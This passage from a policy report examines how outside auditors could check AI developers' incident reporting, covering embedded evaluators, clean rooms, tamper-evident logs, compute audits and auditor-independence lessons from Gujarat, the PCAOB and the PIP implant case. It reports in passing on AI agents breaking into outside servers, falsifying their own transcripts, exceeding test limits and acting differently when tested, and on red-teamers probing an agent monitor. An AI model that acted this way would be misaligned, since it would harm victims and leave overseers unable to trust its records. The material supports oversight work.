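| Staff interviews | Why staff chose a severity class, and where to look for missing reports | Whether their memories are right |
| Complaints from users and victims | Whether the developer left out an event that outsiders noticed | Events that nobody outside noticed |

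Most of these checks require access to records rather than to the model. In the Medicare case, an auditor could check OpenAI's report without running a model or seeing its parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The main exception is checking what caused an incident. If a developer blamed an open internet connection, an auditor might need to run the same model again with the connection closed to see whether it tried to break out.

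### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Outside reviewers used to work mainly from what a company sent them. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This access is enough to test a company's argument, but a reviewer who sees only selected documents is unlikely to find an incident the company left out.

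On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories.

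Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Reuters describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. If it came across an unreported incident, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish the finding.

METR's terms come closest to what an audit of incident reporting would need, but they exclude customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Such an audit would rarely need the design, but the other two exclusions could matter a great deal. If a customer's agent breaks into another company, much of the evidence may be in the customer's data. Developers will usually ask their lawyers whether the law requires them to report an incident, so the best evidence of a deliberate decision not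 to report may be privileged.

METR was already investigating Anthropic's 2026 break-ins, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The investigation could show whether Anthropic understood their causes, but finding out whether it reported every incident would require a separate check.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks and plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to the same post. METR's work covers a single large training run, and its proposed second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about scope.

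Apollo's assessors receive some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its account of these terms comes from Apollo's announcement.

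The rules on talking to staff are the biggest obstacle to finding hidden incidents. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report on HeadTopics, Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

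An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about an unreported break-in would therefore have to let OpenAI know first, unless the engineer was already on the approved list. Apollo could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. That would be useful to readers, but they might not learn that the claim was about a break-in.

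Recent dismissals may also discourage staff from speaking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who believes the two researchers has a reason to stay quiet.

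OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Even short, limited access can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Such testing can show which incidents the company would miss, and an auditor could then search the logs for them.

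### Four ways to protect secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what leaves their premises. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to already public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving outsiders a model to test can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended limits during tests at two outside firms. An audit limited to records avoids the risk from testing but still needs protection against leaks.

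An on-site reading room, or "clean room", lets auditors examine sensitive material on the developer's premises without taking copies away. Companies considering a merger use similar rooms to inspect each other's accounts. But the developer owns the room and the computers, so it may be able to see what the auditors search for. If auditors spend a morning on one test from May, the developer learns which incident they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing tests. Auditors also need to bring in evidence, such as a list of suspicious addresses from Hugging Face that they would want to compare with OpenAI's logs.

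Auditing organisations can split their teams to limit what each person knows. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from its colleagues, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The article adds that Anthropic withholds its model designs partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. But when a team is split, nobody may see how the evidence fits together. At OpenAI, one auditor might have seen only the outage before the Hugging Face attack, and another only the agents' message board. Somebody has to be allowed to see both, and a small organisation may have few people with the skills for that role.

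Redacted reports let the public read the conclusions without the secrets, but readers have to trust the auditor that the missing passages don't matter. METR gives this assurance in both its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR can also publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. For a warning network, however, the redacted detail may be what a victim needs. A report that an agent had entered "a government website in [redacted]" would not have helped Australia. The auditor therefore needs a separate right to give the full finding to a regulator or the victim.

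Timing causes a similar problem. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it should not hold up private warnings, because a victim whose server is still open to attack shouldn't have to wait for the developer to finish its repairs.

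The fourth method is automated analysis. The developer loads its logs into a sealed computer. A program that both sides have checked then analyzes them, for example by counting the agents that contacted outside servers during tests that should have been offline. The auditor sees only the result. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this on specially protected chips, though only with small systems that were not in real use.

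The answer is only as reliable as the logs, and a developer could leave out the logs from the worst week before sealing the computer. The auditor also can't follow up on anything surprising. METR's AI reviewers made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, but its team could check their work against the transcripts, which an auditor who receives only a number can't do.

Repeated questions can also reveal the secrets that the sealed computer is meant to protect. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can distinguish between

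$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

of them. A hostile inspector could work out a secret setting by asking enough questions that each look innocent. The two sides therefore need to limit the questions as well as the answers, which makes it harder to investigate an incident that nobody expected.

### Britain's lost access

AISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows. These agreements don't oblige the US government to let the testing continue.

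Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the government had applied it inconsistently.

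On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long that would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

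Britain is a close American ally, and its institute has a budget of nearly $90 million, about six times that of its American counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin in Delo. If Washington can interrupt even this institute's access, a country with less expertise or worse relations can't count on getting any. Britain regained early access to models, which helps it measure what they can do, but it did not gain a right to search a developer's incident records.

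The law can keep an inspector out even when the developer is willing to let them in. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. NDTV Profit reports that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Under similar restrictions, an Australian official investigating the Medicare break-in might be allowed to see which files the agent opened but not to test the model.

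Brundage and colleagues doubt that competing governments will give each other deep access, and suggest independent auditors as intermediaries. For a single incident, the foreign government could write the question and let an auditor in the developer's country search for the answer. Australia, for example, could have asked for every connection from OpenAI's systems to its government websites during June, while withholding the time of one connection it already knew about from its own server. Australia would have had some evidence that the search was genuine if the answer included that connection, and would have known that something was wrong with the search or the records if it didn't.

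### Checking chips and data centres

Research on verifying international AI agreements focuses mostly on computing power, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A building that holds them needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide. An agreement could require each government to declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Other governments could check the declarations against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales.

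Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check what they had been doing. Brundage and colleagues describe several methods for the highest level of audit, which they think might eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China:

- chips that use cryptography to prove which software they are running;
- logs that show whether anyone has altered them;
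- taking apart a sample of the hardware to look for tampering;
- inspections at short notice, by several teams that don't depend on each other;
- rewards for whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing or theft.

By one very uncertain estimate, audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A large developer can afford that, so technology and politics are bigger obstacles than cost.

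These methods are much better at finding a secret training run than a concealed incident. In an invented data centre with 100,000 chips, 1 percent of them are secretly training a model. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random would find at least one of those with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If a rogue agent had used only eight chips, the same sample would have about a 2 percent chance of including one of them. Even then, the inspectors would have to arrive while the agent was running. A training run may last months, but an agent can break into a server in an hour, and its chips may be used to serve ordinary customers by the next day.

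Computing records could still show whether logs are missing. The invented data centre has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If the chips were busy for 15 million of those hours but the activity logs account for only 12 million, the auditor should ask what used the other three million. The developer might be running a whole system without logs.

A small gap between logged and measured computing would prove little. The Hugging Face attack involved about 1,200 agents. If each had occupied a whole chip for three days, they would have used 86,400 chip-hours, about 0.5 percent of this data centre's weekly capacity. Ordinary measurement errors could hide that much. A matching total also wouldn't show that the logs were accurate, because a false record of a session can account for the right amount of computing.

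Records of network traffic would be more useful for finding incidents, because breaking into another company's systems requires sending traffic out of the data centre. A sealed device could record which outside addresses the machines contacted and when, but not the content. After an attack, inspectors could check whether the victim's address appears in the records. Such a device would have linked Hugging Face's address to OpenAI's systems if the agents had connected directly, but not if they had gone through another company's server. It would also record whom ordinary customers' programs contact, so the agreement would have to restrict who could search the records and for what.

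Whistleblowers are the only source on the list that works equally well for detecting training runs and incidents, because they can report a break-in no matter how little computing power it used. Rewards for exposing undeclared chips could easily cover undeclared incidents too.

### What inspectors still couldn't see

Military systems would probably remain closed to inspectors. A government that hesitates to show an ally a commercial model before its release is unlikely to show a rival the logs of a weapon or an intelligence system. The exemption could also hide civilian incidents. The same data centre may serve military and civilian customers, so a developer could claim after an embarrassing failure that the records belong to a military project. One partial remedy is to declare the size of the closed area and keep its boundary fixed, so that inspectors would notice if it grew.

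Auditors with access to the developer of an open-weight model can learn little about what happened after release, because other people run the copies, but they can still examine what the developer did beforehand. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, it published no safety tests, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had run any, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Auditors could find out from internal records. Lee and Hedlin describe a Chinese proposal, from the developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI, to release riskier models in stages and give vetted researchers access first. During those stages the developer could still keep logs and withdraw the model, but it could do neither after publishing the parameters.

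A developer that controls its own records can delete or change them before an inspector arrives. Logs that reveal tampering make this harder. Each entry contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day, it can't secretly rebuild the chain later. But the chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the developer recorded it, not that the entry was true or that every event was recorded. AI agents can also interfere before an entry is made, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified transcripts. If a developer refuses without good reason to show its records, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

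A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that this can distort results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test. Therefore, an inspector who runs a model for a week and sees no break-in can't conclude that none happened last month. Records of the model's ordinary work are better evidence, if neither the developer nor the model has altered them.

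## Who would check the auditors?

No public body yet inspects the auditors of AI developers. California will require many of them to register from 2029, and researchers have proposed an oversight body like the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States. Until then, a warning network would have to rely on auditors whom the developers choose and often pay.

Even an honest auditor in that position may go easy on a client. If one auditor finds five unreported break-ins at a developer and another finds none at a similar company, other developers will probably prefer to hire the auditor who found none. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that doesn't depend on the result is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable result.

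### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed relevant degrees, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who sent false reports.

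The audit reports were unreliable. A thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, but a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't make a profit from accurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. They chose 233 of these at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

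1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements for a random 20 percent of visits, usually within about a week.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

The clearest sign of cheating was a cluster of readings just below the legal limit. Under the old system, 73 percent of the readings auditors reported for airborne particles fell in a narrow band below the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the repeat measurements. Under the new system, the shares were 39 percent and 14 percent. The gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25, a large improvement that still left a good deal of false reporting.

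Plants under the new system also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions about six months after the last audits, and the journal version of their paper reports a modest average fall in pollutant concentrations of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

A second part of the experiment increased government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. In preliminary results, inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Duflo and colleagues suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. More inspections may have little effect if violations have no consequences.

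### What Gujarat can show about AI

The experiment shows that auditors with the same licences report more honestly when the client can't choose or pay them. The researchers chose at random which plants joined the new system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

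Repeat checks would be harder for AI incidents than for pollution. A smokestack that emits too much on Monday will probably do so the next Monday, whereas an AI agent may break into a server once and leave only a log entry. A second auditor would have to use the same logs as the first, so the developer would have to preserve them.

Two honest auditors may also find different incidents. If a developer has hidden ten and each auditor independently finds 60 percent of them, the second will find two or three that the first missed. Paying auditors by how well they agree would penalize them for bad luck. It would be fairer for the oversight body to test them on incidents it has planted, as auditors can test their own reviewers.

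Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and more willing auditors than the experiment needed, while only a few companies develop frontier models. Each random reassignment would give another organisation access to a developer's secrets. A practical version might assign auditors at random from a small approved list and keep each one with the same developer for two or three years.

Audit requirements also need enforcement. In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group submitted no audit report, and many of those plants faced no punishment.

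### The American audit regulator

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by challenging the accounts. Congress responded to this and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

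The PCAOB inspects auditors every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion, without repeating the whole audit. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to object before the PCAOB publishes the final version.

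The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
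| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures don't give the failure rate of all audits. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. But the figures show that problems can remain common after two decades of inspections. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

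George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's latest inspection results. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the fall in their deficiency rate from 20 to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have put the rate at 14 to 17 percent. He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, the firm whose rate fell most, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about it.

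Ernst & Young attributes the fall in its rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also fell sharply, so audits may have improved across the industry, but the regulator may also have become more lenient, or inspectors may have picked less risky audits. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures why the rates fell, because the draft reports are secret.

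Politics has weakened the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 the board was planning to close its office for investors' interests, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

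In November the PCAOB named one of its five new enforcement units the "Super Intelligence Unit", according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). The unit probably won't oversee AI safety auditors, because the PCAOB's legal powers cover financial audits.

### The PIP breast implants

Private certification failed at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Under European rules, PIP could choose and pay its own certifier, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. The certifier reviewed PIP's documents and quality system and announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, some 300,000 women around the world had received the implants.

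TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. But the invoices would probably have shown that PIP bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's logs with the computing power the developer used.

It took years to establish who was responsible. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on signs of a problem. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the discovery. EU rules now require certifiers to make surprise visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. AI developers would need far more frequent visits, because they can replace their whole monitoring systems in weeks.

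### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar non-profit body for AI auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, but it could pay more than a government salary, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. It could inspect an audit by having a different auditor repeat it with the same access.

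They also try to protect this body from capture. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, and it would have more than one source of money. The PCAOB's recent history supports involving several governments, since a single one has been able to replace its board and cut its budget. But governments that disagree about AI might block each other's candidates, and the United States has so far opposed global AI rules.

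Accreditation would have several tiers. An auditor would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in a speciality such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

For the conflict over payment, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives without choosing one:

- **Insurers** could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a developer's risks. But an insurer cares about harm that leads to claims and may not care whether the developer warned a foreign government.
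- **A regulator** could collect the money and pay the auditors, much as the central fund did in Gujarat.
- **An industry levy** could finance audits through an independent body, as long as the companies don't control it.
- **Business customers** in sensitive fields such as healthcare could pay, though they may know too little to judge the audit.

A fund run by a regulator has the best supporting evidence and would suit audits of incident reporting, which benefit the public more than any single customer. The regulator should also choose the auditor. If the developer chooses, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please it, whoever pays.

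### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), one of them requires a state agency to open a public register of auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier draft at $5 million to $10 million a year.

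The legislature weakened one safeguard. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. According to the summary of the final law, auditors may not seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as they finish a favourable report.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state must publish criteria for these "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. An organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one.

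Under an early draft of the bill, if a customer sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the customer could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law says only that an audit is relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to get audited, but also less reason to shop for an easy certificate.

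Fathom, which sponsored the bill, also has an author on the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the paper's proposal and the law are not fully independent. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that tech trade associations opposed an earlier draft.

California's rules are much like Gujarat's before the experiment. Both have qualified auditors, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of removal, and both let the client choose and pay the auditor. The Californian system may work better, because its courts and regulators have more resources. But neither law, as summarised or published, includes the random assignment or routine repeat checks that Duflo and colleagues tested.

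### Public auditors

A government could employ the auditors itself, so that they don't depend on clients for pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power site. These inspectors don't need a plant's invitation and can't lose it as a client.

Public inspectors have other reasons to be lenient. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had earlier let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspections, and the commission's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to limit the owner's financial losses. A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset could be even more reluctant to embarrass them, especially in front of other countries.

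Public auditors would still be better for evidence that private firms can't see, such as classified records. For other evidence, a public body could select and pay private auditors and use its own staff to repeat some of their work. This would need fewer civil servants than a fully public audit service, and the developer would have no say in who does the audit.

### Too few people, and too many shares

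Only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI when Brundage and colleagues published their paper in January 2026. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. The team of six it later had at OpenAI would have been about a third of its staff, unless Apollo had grown by then.

The shortage makes ordinary independence rules hard to apply. In other industries, auditors often have to limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of their income. An auditor that works only for frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be that many. It could also take other work, but not consulting for the developers it audits. Enron's auditor also worked as its consultant, which was part of the problem there.

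Many of the people best qualified to be auditors own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work there. Some can't easily sell their shares because the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. If finding a hidden incident could cut the value of an auditor's shares by $500,000, nobody should have to rely on the auditor's good character. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. These rules are a reasonable compromise for people who explain how a model works, but a shareholder shouldn't decide whether an event had to be reported.

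The shortage may affect audits of incident reporting less than other AI audits. Much of the work is comparing tickets, logs and emails, which cybersecurity investigators and financial auditors already know how to do. A team could have one or two AI specialists and recruit the rest from those much larger professions.

### How states check each other

An international network would also have to check its member governments, since a national authority could receive an incident report and never pass it on. Three existing programmes send outsiders to assess national authorities.

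| Programme | Who does the checking | What they assess | What can follow a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's joint external evaluations | Experts from other countries and international bodies | Ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies | Recommendations |
| Safety audits by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency | ICAO's auditors | How well a state supervises aviation | Public warning; other states may restrict flights |
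| Mutual evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | Officials from other member countries | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | Public listing, which makes banks and investors wary |

WHO's evaluations are voluntary. A country first scores itself, and then a visiting team discusses the scores with local officials before publishing a report. This encourages countries to take part, but it also lets them argue for higher scores. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between a country's score and how quickly it detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Older populations and better testing in rich countries may have hidden some benefit, so this doesn't prove that the evaluations are useless, but it does show the danger of assessing what a country has on paper.

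ICAO has no power to ground an airline, but its audits have had clearer effects because other governments act on them. In 2015, ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand then reorganised its regulator and reinspected its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

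The FATF's public lists put even more pressure on governments. In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but almost all of them still scored poorly on making those laws work to prevent money laundering in private companies.

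These evaluations can also favour powerful countries. FATF members approve the reports together, so the country under review can lobby the other members, who know that they will be reviewed too. In 2016 the United States received the lowest rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF didn't list it. The FATF's criteria may explain this without favouritism, since the country did well on other points. Still, investors can avoid a small country much more easily than the United States.

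An AI network would face the same difficulty. Its reviewers could phone a contact point at night, send it a simulated notification, and check how long real company reports had waited before anyone forwarded them. Such a drill in Australia might have revealed the unread inbox before OpenAI's email arrived. If a small member failed, the others could withhold sensitive warnings until it improved. They couldn't easily do that to the United States or China, because they would need the reports that only those governments can send.

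### Does every checker need a checker?

An old objection is that if developers need auditors because they can't be trusted, then auditors need an oversight body for the same reason, that body needs a government to watch it, and so on without end. On this view, adding another layer only moves the problem.

The objection is right that no layer can provide certainty, but the layers don't have to be equally large. Suppose that a second auditor repeats a random 20 percent of audits, a third repeats 20 percent of those, and so on forever. The total work, compared with the original audits alone, is

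$$1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25$$

Even an endless chain of checks would cost only a quarter more than no checking at all. In practice, the chain could stop after two or three layers because so little would be left to check.

Checks can also deter dishonest auditors without catching all of them. As with developers deciding whether to report an incident, the expected penalty only has to exceed what the auditor gains by lying. If keeping the client is worth $3 million, the auditor's licence is worth $10 million and a repeat audit exposes half of all lies, the oversight body would have to repeat more than 60 percent of audits. At that rate, the whole endless chain would cost two and a half times as much as the original audits alone. If the developer can't choose or pay the auditor, the gain might fall to $500,000, and repeating just over 10 percent of audits would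 be enough. The Gujarat reforms therefore reduce the cost of checking auditors, as well as making the first audit more honest.

The threat of losing a licence also has to be credible. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal left four large accounting firms instead of five, which made it harder for regulators to threaten another. If there were only a few AI audit firms, an oversight body might hesitate to bar any of them. Fines, or bans on individual people within a firm, would be more credible threats.

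Liability can add to the pressure on auditors, because victims can sue without the oversight body's permission. The PIP case shows how slow such lawsuits can be. A frontier model could also do far more damage than an auditor could pay for, so unlimited liability might deter auditors from working with the riskiest developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice, while making sure that either the auditor or the developer is still responsible for harm.

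Publication lets outsiders check the body at the top of the chain. Kramer had no official role, but he was able to question the PCAOB's results because it has to publish its findings on each firm, with dates. He couldn't find out whether anyone had removed findings, because the law keeps the drafts confidential. An AI oversight body could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its board had changed and why, while leaving out the developer's secrets.

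Auditing bodies can also check one another. European countries each have a national body that accredits certification companies, and these bodies regularly evaluate one another. For AI, a British auditor could repeat part of an American audit, and a Japanese auditor could later repeat part of the British auditor's work. They might all become lenient, as the FATF's members might, but a leak or a victim's complaint would then embarrass several countries at once.

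The regress objection is strongest when all the checkers rely on the same evidence. Suppose that three auditors each miss 40 percent of the hidden incidents that left a trace in a developer's logs. If they work independently, all three will miss only $0.4^3$, or about 6 percent. But if 20 percent of the hidden incidents left no trace in those logs, the share that everyone misses is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.064 \approx 25\%$$

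A fourth auditor with the same logs could reduce this only to about 22 percent, and no number of auditors could bring it below 20. Evidence from outside the logs, such as a victim's server records or an employee's account, could bring it lower. Auditors who rely on AI reviewers have a similar problem. If they all use the same model to read the transcripts, they may all overlook the same break-in, and a repeat audit will confirm the mistake.
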